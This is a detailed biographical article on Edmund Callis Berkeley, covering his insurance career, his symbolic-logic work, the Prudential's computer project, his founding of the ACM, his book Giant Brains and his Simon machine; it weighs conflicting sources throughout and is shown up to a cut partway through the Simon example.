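# Edmund Callis Berkeley: From Prudential Actuary to Computing Popularizer

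## Education, insurance work and naval service, 1926–1946

Edmund Callis Berkeley (1909–1988) was an American insurance actuary and one of the first people to explain computers to the general public. In 1947 he started the society that became the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), now one of the main professional bodies in computer science. His *Giant Brains* (1949) was the first full-length popular account of computers, according to *From Tabulators to Early Computers in the U.S. Life Insurance Industry* (Yates, 1993). He also founded a computer magazine, which he used to argue that the people who build computers are responsible for how they are used. Many in the industry came to accept him as its conscience, according to the biography in the IEEE Computer Society's *Edmund C. Berkeley*. When the Society of Actuaries' newsletter printed *Computers* (Berkeley, 1980), his look back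 at his own old forecasts, the newsletter's editor introduced him as a pioneer actuary in the computer field.

Reference works disagree about Berkeley's birthday, but late March is the best guess. Longo (2013), in *On the Procrustean Bed*, gives March 20, 1909, and the IEEE Computer Society gives March 21. A note from the Computer History Museum gives February 22. SNAC's *Berkeley, Edmund Callis*, an archival directory entry that reproduces this note, gives August 10 in its own data field. The August date deserves little weight because the same field puts his death in October 1988, while the museum's note on that page gives March 7.

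### Harvard and the first insurance jobs

Berkeley entered Harvard in 1926, intending to become a mining engineer. After a year he decided to be a creative mathematician instead, partly because he found the data and conclusions of mining engineering "distressingly inaccurate". He graduated summa cum laude in 1930. Longo lists his subject as mathematics, while the IEEE Computer Society and the archives list it as mathematics and logic.

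In a commencement address on June 19, 1930, Berkeley said that the biggest change in the seniors since their freshman year was that they had gained "methods of thinking, a set of tools for finding out facts". They would keep these methods even if they forgot the facts, because the methods had become habit. Longo treats this idea as the theme of Berkeley's whole life. A student speech is weak evidence for such a broad claim, though the memos Berkeley wrote eleven years later do propose a tool of this kind.

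Berkeley graduated into the Depression, when more than four million Americans were out of work. By his own later account, his parents repeatedly urged him to join a big business with a secure and rising income, and he gave in to what he called "the Circe of being practical". He became a clerk in the actuarial department of Mutual Life in New York. In *Edmund Berkeley and the Origins of ACM*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Atsushi Akera explains his move into insurance more kindly, citing the industry's benevolent image at the time and its need for mathematicians. But Akera also says Berkeley joined the Prudential straight from Harvard, omitting Mutual Life, so Berkeley's account is the better guide to his first job, even if hindsight colored it.

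Berkeley still had larger ambitions. Akera describes early writings in which Berkeley, excited by the New Deal, argued that mathematicians might soon learn to analyze and correct the faults in industrial capitalism that produced glut and scarcity at the same time.

In 1934 he inherited a little over $8,000, left Mutual Life and spent three and a half months traveling through ten European countries, including the Soviet Union. That autumn, according to Longo, he joined the actuarial department of the Prudential in Newark, New Jersey. The IEEE Computer Society and the archives also give 1934, but Yates gives 1938, citing an obituary. The IEEE Computer Society's biography, which lists the same obituary among its sources, places him at the Prudential from 1934 but describes him as "entering the computer field" in 1938, as an actuary using punched-card machines there. Someone probably mistook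 the year he began working with the machines for the year he was hired. He passed his last actuarial examinations in 1941.

### Punched cards and symbolic logic

The machines were punched-card tabulators, electromechanical devices that sort, count, add and print data held as holes in cards. Life insurers depended on them more than most businesses did. Yates explains that information was a life insurer's only product, while a manufacturer handles information to make something else. By the 1890s some companies had over a million policies in force, and a policy could run for decades. In 1895 a Prudential actuary invented a card sorter that outperformed anything then offered by Herman Hollerith, whose tabulating system had counted the 1890 census.

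Insurance work involved little hard mathematics. Apart from the actuaries' studies of risk, it consisted mostly of producing bills, receipts, policies and reports. Insurers therefore pressed manufacturers for tabulators that could print numbers, and later for ones that could print names and addresses.

Berkeley (1949), in *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, describes how an office used punched-card machines. Clerks punched the facts about each person into the 80 columns of a card, then carried stacks of cards from one machine to the next, such as from the sorter to the tabulator. Each machine had a plugboard, a panel of sockets joined by wires, that determined what it did with the cards. Someone had to decide the order of the steps and the wiring of each board, and a poor plan wasted machine time. By Berkeley's figures for the late 1940s, a sorter took 0.15 seconds to sort one card on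 one column. Sorting a million cards on one column therefore took about 42 hours, so a plan that needed one fewer sort saved a full working week of machine time.

Berkeley thought that symbolic logic could help with such planning. Symbolic logic is reasoning written as algebra, with statements that are true or false in place of numbers. The branch he used goes back to the English mathematician George Boole, who published *The Laws of Thought* in 1854. If a true statement has the value 1 and a false one the value 0, then "not", "and" and "or" can be written as arithmetic. For statements P and Q with values p and q, "not P" has the value 1 − p, "P and Q" has the value pq, and "P or Q" has the value p + q − pq.

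*Giant Brains* has an example from the drafting of rules for a group insurance plan. Let P be "John Doe is eligible for insurance" and Q be "John Doe requires a medical examination". The rule "if he is eligible, then he requires an examination" has the value 1 − p + pq, which gives four cases:

| Eligible (p) | Examination required (q) | 1 − p + pq | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | kept |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | kept |
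| 1 | 0 | 0 | broken |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | kept |

A drafter might miss the second row, which shows that under this wording the company can send an ineligible man to the doctor without breaking any rule. To examine eligible employees and nobody else, the company must write "if and only if", which has the value 1 − p − q + 2pq and comes to 0 in that row as well. This is easy to see without algebra when there are only two conditions, but each new condition doubles the number of cases, so ten conditions produce 1,024. Berkeley argued that people who check so many cases by hand start to make mistakes, and so leave conflicts and loopholes in their contracts.

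He had been working on this for some years before the memos historians usually cite. In 1937 he wrote a paper on Boolean algebra and its uses in insurance for the American Institute of Actuaries. The logician Alonzo Church reviewed it the next year, according to the list in *Alonzo Church's JSL Reviews*. *An Introduction to Boolean Algebra* (1964), an article for British actuarial students, still took its examples of life-office practice from Berkeley's paper.

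### The memos of 1941–42

By 1941 Berkeley was Assistant Mathematician at the Prudential. In memos and reports to H. J. Volk, an assistant secretary of the company, he looked for places where symbolic logic might be useful. In one proposal, he called for an algebra that would help find the best sequence of tabulating operations for a complicated insurance job and the best wiring for the machines.

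The wiring of a plugboard closely resembles a formula. *Giant Brains* gives the example of the selector, a part of the tabulator that takes in a number, a, and checks one column of the card for a certain punch. Let p be 1 if the punch is there and 0 if it is not. One exit of the selector then delivers a × p and the other delivers a × (1 − p). Suppose that the punch marks a card for women and that a is a count of people. The count comes out at the first exit for women and at the second for men, and the operator wires each exit to its own column of the printed table. A planner can use these formulas to work out the wiring on paper before anyone connects it.

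The engineer Claude Shannon had already shown, in work published in 1938, that the same algebra fits electrical switches. Two switches in a row pass current only if the first *and* the second are closed; two side by side pass it if the first *or* the second is. Berkeley wanted to apply the algebra to equipment that an insurance office already had. Yates calls his work a predecessor of computer programming. The comparison is fair to the kind of thinking involved, since Berkeley was trying to work out on paper the best order for a fixed set of machine operations. But Yates reports proposals and discussions, and no tabulating job that the algebra shortened.

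Berkeley and a few colleagues also met from time to time in New York with people from Metropolitan Life, Equitable Life, IBM and Bell Telephone Laboratories to discuss symbolic logic and tabulators. He was not the only actuary thinking along these lines. As early as 1936, a British actuarial journal published an article urging actuaries to count in base two or base eight so that they could use electronics.

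He also looked for someone who might build something better than a tabulator, and late in 1941 he was in touch with Bell Laboratories about its relay computing machine. A relay is an electrically operated switch that a magnet pulls one way and a spring pulls back. Its two positions can stand for yes and no, or for 1 and 0, so it suits Boole's algebra very well.

General Electric was experimenting with a different kind of machine, an analog "electric network calculating machine" that represented numbers as continuously varying physical quantities. Berkeley visited the company's laboratories in Schenectady, New York, and reported to Volk on February 9, 1942. The engineers asked how their machine might solve problems for an insurer. He gave them several examples, including underwriting, in which the company classifies applicants by risk according to whether they meet certain conditions. Berkeley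 told them that this kind of work needed a machine for yes-or-no logic.

Berkeley did not rule out analog machines for insurance work. *Giant Brains* mentions one that R. E. Beard of the Pearl Assurance Company in Britain built and used to compute certain annuity values to three figures. Unlike a classification, which is either right or wrong, an annuity value can be slightly off and still be useful.

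A Mr. Kuehni of General Electric asked whether the Prudential would pay between $100,000 and $250,000 to have a new machine developed and produced. Berkeley answered that it would if the savings justified the expense, and that it already spent about that much every year on punched-card equipment. Yates infers from such reports that the manufacturers were learning about their market from Berkeley while he learned about the technology from them. She suggests that General Electric may have learned to stay out of that market.

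### The Navy and Aiken's laboratory

Berkeley went on active duty as a Naval Reserve officer in 1942. According to Longo, he first supervised the distribution of supplies at an inspector's office in Newark, and then served at Harvard. According to Akera and the archives, he was a mathematician at the Naval Proving Ground in Dahlgren, Virginia, and Akera adds that he worked in the ballistics section. He may have served in Newark before Dahlgren, but neither Longo nor Akera mentions both postings.

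The accounts all agree on Berkeley's most important naval posting, which was to the Computation Laboratory at Harvard under Howard Aiken, a professor then serving as a Naval Reserve commander. The laboratory ran the IBM Automatic Sequence-Controlled Calculator, or Harvard Mark I, which Aiken had conceived and IBM had helped to build. "Sequence-controlled calculator" was the 1940s name for a machine that carries out a long series of operations without a person intervening between steps. This was the major change from a room of tabulators, where clerks carried the cards from one step to the next.

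The Mark I began operating in April 1944 and ran almost around the clock, producing results for the Navy. *Giant Brains* describes a machine about 50 feet long and 8 feet high, with more than 760,000 parts, over 3,000 relays and 500 miles of wire. It handled 23-digit numbers and added two of them in 3/10 of a second. Much of its arithmetic was mechanical. A five-horsepower motor turned shafts and gears, and the machine stored each number as the positions of a row of ten-position counters.

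The machine read its instructions from a paper tape, each row of which had room for 24 holes in three groups of eight. The first group specified where to take a number from, the second where to send it, and the third which operation to perform. A row with holes 3, 2 and 1 in the first group, 3 and 2 in the second and 7 in the third made the machine take the number in counter 7, add it into counter 6, and go on to the next row. Writing such a tape would have been a recognizable task to anyone who had spent years arranging the steps of tabulator jobs.

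Most of Berkeley's time with the Mark I fell after the war, though writers often place him on its wartime crew. Akera's article in Communications of the ACM opens by calling him one of the officers who operated the machine during the war, but later says that he joined the laboratory in August 1945 and left in April 1946. Japan announced its surrender on August 15, 1945, so by those dates he served there in wartime for two weeks at most. Longo has him working beside Grace Hopper, later a famous programmer, 28 years before August 1972, which would mean 1944. In the acknowledgments of *Giant Brains*, Berkeley himself wrote of "ten months in 1945-46", a month or two longer than Akera's dates allow, so he may have arrived early that summer.

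It is also unclear which machine he worked on. Akera says it was the Mark I. According to Yates, Longo, the IEEE Computer Society and the archives, it was the Mark II, a relay calculator that Aiken's group was developing for the Navy as the laboratory's next machine. He may well have worked on both, since the Mark I was running while the Mark II was under construction in the same laboratory. Yates says that he worked with Aiken on constructing the Mark II, while the IEEE Computer Society and the archives name the project without specifying his role. This evidence supports little more than calling him a member of the Mark II team, and it gives no reason to call him one of the designers.

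Berkeley was interested in computing machinery before these months at Harvard, although Akera traces his enthusiasm to them. Berkeley thanked Aiken warmly and called the assignment "a really stimulating experience". But he had been questioning Bell Laboratories and General Electric about calculating machines before he joined the Navy, and in June 1949 he wrote that *Giant Brains* had taken more than seven years, which means he had begun it by the first half of 1942. *Edmund Berkeley, computers, and modern methods of thinking* (Longo, 2004) traces his ideas about early computers to symbolic logic. At Harvard he saw one large calculator in operation and another being built, both at close range. Yates credits the Mark II with giving him a technical understanding that was rare among insurance men, and he took it back to the Prudential in 1946.

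## The Prudential computer project and the founding of the ACM, 1946–1953

Berkeley returned to the Prudential in 1946 as a methods analyst, studying how the office did its paperwork and looking for cheaper ways to do it. He soon asked to investigate how "present scientific research" might help the company. Harry Volk, who had received Berkeley's memos on symbolic logic and was now second vice president, agreed and assigned him the investigation as Job 42.

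### Job 42

At first the job covered many kinds of office machines. According to Akera's article in Communications of the ACM, Berkeley's early reports discussed the fax machine and new business devices from RCA as well as calculating machines. Akera also mentions a practical reason for the review, the Guertin Act, which forced insurers to recalculate various rates. Yates doubts that the law had much to do with Berkeley's interest in computers. She found that his papers from the period do not mention this recalculation and deal with other uses, especially premium billing.

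Between August 1 and December 31, 1946, Berkeley made 60 visits to discuss how insurers could use the new machines. In November he finished the first draft of a specification for the Prudential's own sequence-controlled calculator. He wanted it to run overnight unattended, a goal that Yates says took the industry decades to achieve. He also wanted the manufacturer and the Prudential to cooperate closely at every stage of the design.

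On December 6, Berkeley ran a real problem on a general-purpose relay calculator at Bell Laboratories, computing the cost of a change of policy through a long series of table look-ups and calculations. He believed that nobody had run an insurance problem on a sequence-controlled calculator before, and he wanted to prove "beyond the shadow of a doubt" that it could be done. The trial succeeded, but it involved a lot of calculation and little paper. The Prudential's largest job, premium billing, took a few simple sums per customer and produced millions of documents, so the trial was weak evidence that a machine could handle it.

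Akera thinks a symposium at Harvard in January 1947 turned these inquiries into a systematic search. He writes that Berkeley was ready to approach manufacturers by mid-April, but Yates cites two earlier proposals, one from Eckert and Mauchly's company dated February 18 and one from Raytheon dated March 31. Engineering Research Associates, another young computer firm, suggested that the Prudential might share the cost of a machine with Metropolitan Life.

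Berkeley also promoted computers to his fellow actuaries. On May 8 he told the Actuarial Society of America that "mechanical brains" cost $100,000 to $125,000, much less than a comparable set of tabulators and their operators. He expected computers to cut clerical work and let actuaries do calculations they "now only dream of doing".

### The specification and the offer

J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly had designed ENIAC, the first large-scale digital electronic computer, during the war. Their company in Philadelphia was now developing the machine that became the UNIVAC. On May 16, 1947, the Prudential received their second proposal, which had Berkeley's requirements in one column and their answers in another. Yates describes the main points:

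| | Berkeley's requirement | Eckert and Mauchly's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a stored number | 20 milliseconds at most | under 2 milliseconds |
| Large stored tables | quick access in any order | difficult, because the machine reads a tape in sequence |
| Checking the input | a medium that people and machines can both read, such as punched paper tape | magnetic tape, with a printout for anyone who wants to check it |

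The company offered to retrieve a stored number more than ten times as fast as Berkeley had asked. The Prudential handled about 11 million policies a month, so one machine running day and night would have had just under a quarter of a second for each. In that time it could fetch about 11 numbers at the speed Berkeley requested, or 115 at the speed offered. But it would also have to read in customers' records and print their bills at a rate of more than four a second.

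Printing was still a problem in 1952, when a committee of the Society of Actuaries reported that printing directly from magnetic tape meant using a typewriter that worked one character at a time. Yates argues that Berkeley understood the problem and pushed a company that was used to scientific customers to think about input and output.

Berkeley preferred Eckert and Mauchly partly because they were the only prospective suppliers who had offered to spend a day or two studying the Prudential's typical problems at no charge. He had also decided against IBM, which supplied the Prudential's punched-card equipment. In a confidential memo of May 13, he argued that IBM had too much money tied up in punched cards to introduce electronic machines quickly, and that it had a record of delaying or suppressing new devices. He criticized its engineering too, citing Aiken's trouble with the relays in the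 Mark I. He expected no modern electronic machine from IBM for four or five years, "and probably much longer".

This was a good forecast about IBM, which brought out its 701 scientific computer in 1953, but he wrongly assumed that a small new company would be much faster. Before a meeting, he wrote down his superiors' other worries. The Prudential's investment in IBM might lose value, and IBM might use its influence when the proposal reached the board.

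### The savings estimate

Berkeley needed to show that a computer would pay for itself. He borrowed a mathematician and a machine supervisor, without explicit authorization, and together they estimated that an electronic machine would save 230,000 hours of labor a year in premium billing on 11.22 million records.

If each record produced one bill a month, the Prudential sent out about 134.6 million bills a year, and the 230,000 hours saved would come to only about six seconds of labor per bill. At 2,000 hours a year per clerk, the saving equals the work of about 115 people. Berkeley valued it at $250,000 a year, or about $1.09 an hour.

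As Akera points out, the estimate left out the cost of the machine. It also relied on hypothetical specifications, since nobody had yet built the machine. Another large expense was the one-time job of putting the records into a form the computer could read. The Prudential had not yet moved premium billing onto punched cards, so it had no existing card file to convert. If a clerk needed one minute to enter each record, 11.22 million records would take 187,000 hours, or most of the first year's saving. Berkeley knew about this expense but set it aside when he told his superiors that the purchase price was less than half a year's rent on the company's IBM equipment.

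Later experience also suggests caution about the labor figure. According to Yates, insurers that bought computers in the 1950s did not reduce their clerical staff. A Labor Department study found that office staff growth at such companies slowed from 4.2% to 2.4% a year between 1954 and 1964. The machines saved labor, but the companies were growing fast enough to use it elsewhere.

### The contract and its cancellation

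Berkeley recommended Eckert and Mauchly's company on May 24, 1947, under headings such as "Success Very Likely" and "Purchase Price Low". He had earlier asked the National Bureau of Standards to supervise a contract for the Prudential, as it was doing for the Census Bureau, but the Bureau of Standards could not work for a private firm. The Prudential therefore dealt with the company directly. The contract, dated August 4, was worth $20,000. It set development milestones and gave the Prudential an option to buy a machine.

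Eckert and Mauchly repeatedly missed the milestones. The Prudential renegotiated them and still signed a contract in 1948 to buy a UNIVAC for $150,000, with delivery due in June 1950. Yates dates the signing to December 8, five months after Berkeley resigned. The order included devices for copying data from cards to tape and from tape to cards, which would let the Prudential keep using its punched-card equipment alongside the computer.

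Remington Rand, IBM's main rival in punched-card machines, bought the struggling company in 1950. It decided that $150,000 was far too low a price and tried to renegotiate. In 1951 it got the contract canceled by threatening the Prudential with a long and expensive lawsuit. The Prudential got its development money back and never installed a UNIVAC.

According to the IEEE Computer Society's biography, Berkeley took part in studies that "led to the purchase of a Univac I". His work did lead to a signed purchase contract, but the biography omits that the contract was later cancelled. The Prudential was not among the first insurers to computerize.

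Berkeley's choice of premium billing held up better than his choice of supplier. The Society of Actuaries set up a committee without him in 1948, and after four years it also concluded that the largest gains would come from routine work such as billing. The committee's chairman, Malvin Davis of Metropolitan Life, presented the results in *Adaptations of Electronic Machines to Life Insurance Operations* (1952). Davis said computers were by then reliable enough for an insurer's daily office work.

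### Why Berkeley resigned

Berkeley left the Prudential in July 1948, and there are two explanations for his departure. In his own account, which Longo quotes, he spent about two-thirds of his time after the war on how the company could use electronic equipment. He called this the most satisfying mix of work and pleasure he had yet found. Then "a change of vice-presidents resulted in extensive curtailment of this assignment."

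Akera gives much the same account, based on Berkeley's papers. The vice president who had supported the work left, and his successor, F. Bruce Gerhard, liked it less. The delays at Eckert and Mauchly's company also damaged Berkeley's credibility. Before resigning, Berkeley noted that Gerhard's philosophy was "hard to deal with" in work like his.

The change of vice presidents probably came earlier than this account suggests. In the memos Akera cites, Berkeley wrote to Volk on February 22, 1947, and to Gerhard by March 14. If Gerhard had taken over by then, he was in charge when the Prudential signed the August contract, and Berkeley worked under him for more than a year. The missed milestones may therefore have mattered as much as the new boss.

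Berkeley had also been thinking of leaving since at least December 1946, when Volk was still there. That month he sketched plans for a consulting firm, listed a book called "Giant Brains" among his projects and drafted an advertisement for a partner with "immense enthusiasm & small capital deposit". He listed "Prudential hold" as one of the obstacles. Akera thinks Berkeley stayed another year and a half for the security of the job, since he had a wife and two children.

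The second explanation comes from archive guides. *Guide to the Edmund C. Berkeley papers* (Lott and Gulbronson, 2007) describes a "hazards project" at the Prudential to identify the greatest modern hazards. It says that Berkeley concluded nuclear war was the greatest, and that he quit because the company then abandoned the project and forbade him to work on it even in his own time. The guide to his papers at the Charles Babbage Institute, which SNAC reproduces, adds that the Prudential feared for its reputation. A shorter catalog description on SNAC mentions the hazards project but not the ban.

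None of these three guides cites a memo, letter or report, and their wording is so similar that they probably share a source, so they should not count as independent evidence. Akera used the Babbage Institute papers and cites Berkeley's letter to Gerhard of July 7, 1948, but does not mention a hazards study. Neither does Yates in her account of Berkeley's work at the Prudential.

The story could still be true. An insurer has good reason to study hazards, and Berkeley could have fitted such a project into the third of his time that he did not spend on electronic equipment. He might also have left it out of his own account, since he told his Harvard classmates in 1955 that McCarthyism had made him more careful about what he said. But his notes to himself in 1948 are about Gerhard and the job. The curtailment of his computer work is the better-supported reason, and no known document records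 the ban.

### From a trade committee to a society

By the time he resigned, Berkeley had already started the ACM. To keep up with the new machines, he had first assembled a committee on sequence-controlled calculators in May 1947 within the Life Office Management Association, an insurance trade body. The committee could give insurers a common voice in dealing with suppliers, but it did not include the mathematicians and engineers designing the machines, so Berkeley decided that he needed a broader group.

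He had already heard a proposal for it at the Harvard symposium. Aiken had expected about 60 people, but 336 came, according to *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947). At the closing session on January 10, Samuel Caldwell, who directed the Center of Analysis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), appealed for a freer exchange of information. He said that companies kept their work private to protect patents and that the armed forces classified theirs. Akera adds that Caldwell also had a personal motive, because a secret military computer project at MIT was overshadowing his own work.

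*ACM Established to Develop Communication About Computing*, in *Communications of the ACM*, credits Caldwell with calling for a professional association. Caldwell did want one, but Akera notes that he suggested that existing committees of the National Research Council could draft its charter. Berkeley took up the idea without involving the Council.

Some of the best-known people in the field were reluctant to form a new association. Berkeley recalled in 1988 that the mathematician John von Neumann had said, "Oh, for heaven's sake, not another association," and that George Stibitz, a pioneer of relay computers, had said much the same. Berkeley responded that "the second-level people" could form one without the field's leading figures. The exact words are doubtful because he was recalling them four decades later, but a letter from von Neumann in September 1947 confirms his reservations. Von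 Neumann thought such a society would eventually be highly desirable but that the time was not yet right, and he wished Berkeley luck in proving him wrong.

On June 25, 1947, Berkeley sent out a notice proposing an "Eastern Association for Computing Machinery". His search for a computer supplier for the Prudential had given him much of the network he needed for a society, and many of the eight people named to its temporary committee came from places he had visited for the company. The committee included Mauchly, John Curtiss of the National Bureau of Standards, and two others from Raytheon and Engineering Research Associates, which had also sent the Prudential proposals.

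By August he had letters of interest from 175 people at 64 organizations. But Samuel Williams, who had been the lead engineer for Bell's relay computers, told a colleague in a letter of July 24 that he was "not in sympathy at all with Ed Berkeley's new organization". He thought there was too little research on computing to justify a separate society, and that the National Research Council's committee on mathematical tables was the logical group to run things. This was closer than Berkeley's plan to what Caldwell had suggested. According to Akera, Williams also objected to someone so junior taking the lead. Even so, he asked to be included if anything came of it, and by January 1953 the masthead of Berkeley's computer magazine listed him on its advisory committee (Berkeley and Associates 1953).

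### The first meetings and the constitution

The association held its first meeting on September 15, 1947, at Columbia University. Da Cruz (2004), in *Early ACM Documents*, places it in Havemeyer Hall and names five scientists from Columbia's Watson Laboratory among the attendees. Berkeley remembered about 57 people attending, while *The Eastern Association for Computing Machinery, the First Professional Computing Organization* (History of Information) gives 78. By then 223 people from 74 organizations had expressed interest. The members elected Curtiss president and Mauchly vice president, and Berkeley volunteered to be secretary.

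They also passed a resolution that the society would advance the "new machinery for computing, reasoning, and other handling of information". This sounds like Berkeley, who had titled his reports to the Prudential that February "New Machinery to Handle Information". The word "reasoning" also made room for symbolic logic in a field most people associated with arithmetic.

More than 300 people came to the next meeting, held in December at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories in Aberdeen, Maryland. Mauchly spoke about the UNIVAC, and von Neumann and Stibitz both gave papers despite their earlier doubts. In January 1948 the association had 350 members, and it dropped "Eastern" from its name.

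Berkeley and the temporary council drafted a constitution in February 1948 and revised it the following year. The members approved it in September 1949, according to ACM. The constitution gave different regions and professions seats on the governing council. Members elected the president and vice president directly, but the council chose the secretary and treasurer. Akera writes that this made Berkeley a "semi-permanent secretary" in practice, and he held the post for six years.

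Franz Alt, an early member of the executive committee, later recalled that the burden of the work in these years "fell mainly upon E.C. Berkeley". Berkeley ceased to be secretary in 1953. Ptak (2015), a bookseller, describes a letter from that July about a vote on a new constitution and new officers, so the change of rules may have contributed to his departure.

### Founder or co-founder

Writers disagree about how much credit Berkeley should get for founding the ACM. The IEEE Computer Society calls him the founder, and the ACM honored him as its "singular founder" in 1972, long after its relations with him had become difficult. Lott and Gulbronson write that he "helped found" it. *Sources for ACM History* (Haigh, Kaplan and Seib, 2007) calls him "a founder" and the ACM's driving force for several years.

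Berkeley can reasonably be called a "co-founder" of the ACM. Caldwell made the public appeal, eight people signed the notice, and Mina Rees, who also served on the early executive committee, remembered both Berkeley and Curtiss as particularly active. The ACM's history describes the society as a "logical outgrowth" of growing interest in computers and cites two other series of meetings in 1946–47. Someone else would probably have started a similar society within a few years.

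But Berkeley was the one who organized the ACM in 1947. He tried the trade committee first, circulated the notice, collected the replies, convened the meeting and then did most of the work. "Founder" is the better word, as long as it does not imply that he acted alone. The most convincing evidence is that Williams, who had no wish to flatter him, was calling it "Ed Berkeley's new organization" seven weeks before it first met.

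## Explaining computers to the public: Giant Brains, Simon and the magazine

After leaving the Prudential in July 1948, Berkeley opened his own firm, Edmund C. Berkeley and Associates, in New York. Lott and Gulbronson describe it as a firm of actuarial consultants, but he soon also advised clients on how to use and market computing machinery, ran correspondence courses in mathematics, logic and computers, and sold books, robots and teaching machines through his own mail-order catalogs. He incorporated the business as Berkeley Enterprises in 1954. In 1960–61 its products included kits for building simple computers as well as items on plants and travel, according to the Computer History Museum's *Edmund C. Berkeley papers*.

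### Giant Brains

John Wiley published *Giant Brains* in November 1949 and reprinted it the following February. Its central chapters cover four machines finished between 1942 and 1946, and Berkeley gave each chapter a title that told the reader what to notice. MIT's differential analyzer, an analog machine, comes under "Measuring". The Harvard Mark I stands for accuracy, ENIAC for speed and Bell Laboratories' relay calculator for reliability. There are also chapters on punched-card machines and on the Kalin-Burkhart Logical-Truth Calculator, which could work out logical truth but could not count, as Montfort (2007) notes in *You Can and Must Understand Giant Brains Now!*

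Berkeley used "mechanical brain" to mean a machine that handles information, moves it automatically from one part to another, and has flexible control over the order of its operations. To explain the parts, he asked the reader to picture a railroad with four stations called input, storage, computer and output. Freight cars carry numbers between the stations, and a control tower telegraphs watchmen to tell them when to open and close the gates.

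Berkeley worked unusually hard to make *Giant Brains* easy to understand. He defined every special term where it first appeared, and used over 80 drawings but no photographs, because a photograph of a computer shows only panels and wires. He told readers to skip whatever bored them. He also reported that the book used fewer than 1,800 different words that had two or more syllables, served to explain something and were not themselves defined.

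Berkeley thanked Rudolf Flesch, a well-known advocate of plain English, among others, for comments. According to the Computer History Museum's *Read Me* (2026), the historian W. Patrick McCray, who opens his book *README* (2025) with *Giant Brains*, says Berkeley hired a writing coach. The coach may have been Flesch.

The word count measures only the difficulty of the vocabulary. A reader who knows all 1,800 words still has to trace current through relay circuits. Christian White, interviewed for Gizmodo's *Giant Brains by Edmund Berkley, 1949*, suspected that the book would be "tough going" without something like a mathematics degree. His warning is too severe for the opening chapters, which need only arithmetic, but fair for parts of the middle.

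Montfort found the chapter on the future especially interesting. In it, Berkeley imagines a library where a person dials "making biscuits" and a screen shows the catalog entries for three or four suitable recipe books. The engineer Vannevar Bush had already proposed a machine for searching a private library, but Montfort points out that Berkeley had everyone in mind, not just researchers as Bush did. Berkeley wrote that the whole book came from one question: "we know enough, but how are we to use what we know?"

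Most of Berkeley's readers had no chance of using a computer. In UC Santa Barbara's *How books helped make computers mainstream*, McCray argues that people had to imagine what computers were before the machines could spread, and that books "helped make these machines legible to people who would never see one".

*Giant Brains* has a good claim to be the first book to explain computers to the public. Montfort, citing a standard history of computing, agrees with Yates and calls it the first "semipopular" book about computers. The claim applies only to books, since Berkeley begins by mentioning "a good deal of news" about the machines. The IEEE Computer Society says that the book "fastened the 'brain' name on computers". Berkeley spread the name but did not invent it, since his preface lists "mechanical brains" among the names people already used for the machines.

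### The argument that machines think

Berkeley devoted his first chapter to the question of whether machines can think. His argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can yet find out what thinking is by watching a brain do it, because nobody can observe the detailed structure of a living brain at work without harming it.
2. We must therefore define thinking by the behavior that we already call thinking. Examples are adding 12 and 8, reading a signpost and choosing a road, and using a map to find 305 Main Street in Kalamazoo.
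3. Machines can do all of these things. The Mark I adds 23-digit numbers. The Bell machine can test whether a number is bigger than 3 and choose its next process accordingly. It could also store a list of Kalamazoo's blocks and search it for the address.
4. Therefore, a machine can think.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Berkeley supports it by saying that if we found a dog or a horse that could add and tell us the answers, we would certainly say that it could think. We probably would, but partly because a horse that could add could presumably do much else. An adding machine's ability to add gives us no reason to presume the same. Berkeley accepts that an ordinary desk adding machine passes his first test, so even a machine far too simple to be a mechanical brain can "think" in his sense.

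In his second chapter, Berkeley defines thinking as "computing, reasoning, and other handling of information". By that definition, his conclusion that machines can think is true but unsurprising, and the disagreement is about whether "thinking" is a good word for handling information.

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, later argued that such words do harm. In 1976 he objected that computer scientists were giving the public metaphors that people absorbed without understanding their implications, as the Complete Review's *README* recounts from McCray's book. "Giant brain" is an obvious example of what worried him, though he was not writing about Berkeley.

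Berkeley had given a partial answer in his preface. He agreed that the machines were not alive, but wrote that treating things as persons helps to make a subject vivid, and compared his language to drawing a political party as an elephant. This is a good defense of the book, where circuit diagrams soon follow the metaphor. It is a weaker defense for people who picked up the phrase from the title and never saw the diagrams.

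He also limited his claim, writing that no machine yet built could think intuitively, make bright guesses, determine all its own instructions, or perceive and interpret complex situations around it, all of which a fox could do. The art critic Jasia Reichardt later made a similar point in *Computer art*, writing that computers lacked imagination, intuition and emotion. Berkeley, however, expected machines to acquire most or all of the abilities on his list.

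Berkeley insisted all his life that *Giant Brains* had been right, according to the IEEE Computer Society. In 1961 he wrote in *Computers and Automation*, the magazine he edited, that computers were coming close to meeting the English mathematician Alan Turing's challenge of conversing so well that a person could not tell the machine from a human being. Turing's test also relies on behavior, but it is much harder to pass than the book's tests. Berkeley based his optimism on two articles about computer conversation that his magazine had published.

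### Simon

Berkeley best explained computers through Simon, a machine he designed himself and named after Simple Simon in the nursery rhyme. He presented the idea to the Association for Symbolic Logic in 1947 and described it in the third chapter of *Giant Brains*. At each point in the design, he made the simplest choice that would still give a true mechanical brain.

Simon works with only four numbers, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which it stores in pairs of relays as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each pair is a register, which holds one piece of information. The design in the book has 15 registers: one for input, eight for storage, five for computing and one for output. Accounts of the finished machine usually give it 16.

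It can perform four operations:

- **Addition** works like turning through right angles. One quarter turn and then three more leave you facing the way you started, so 1 + 3 = 0.
- **Negation** finds the turn in the other direction. The negative of 1 is 3.
- **Greater than** gives 1 if the first number is larger than the second and 0 if it is not.
- **Selection** chooses the number a if a statement is true and b if it is false. With p as the statement's value, the result is ap + b(1 − p), which joins the two outputs of the tabulator's selector into a single formula.

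To add 1 and 2, the operator punches three lines on an input tape: 00 for "add", 01 for 1 and 10 for 2. A second tape carries the program. Each instruction on it moves one piece of information from one register to another, and gives the receiving register's code before the sending register's.

| Program tape | What moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1101, 0001 | input to C4 | C4 holds the operation, "add" |
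| 1010, 0001 | input to C1 | C1 holds 1 |
| 1011, 0001 | input to C2 | C2 holds 2 |
| 1111, 1110 | C5 to output | both lamps light, which means 3 |

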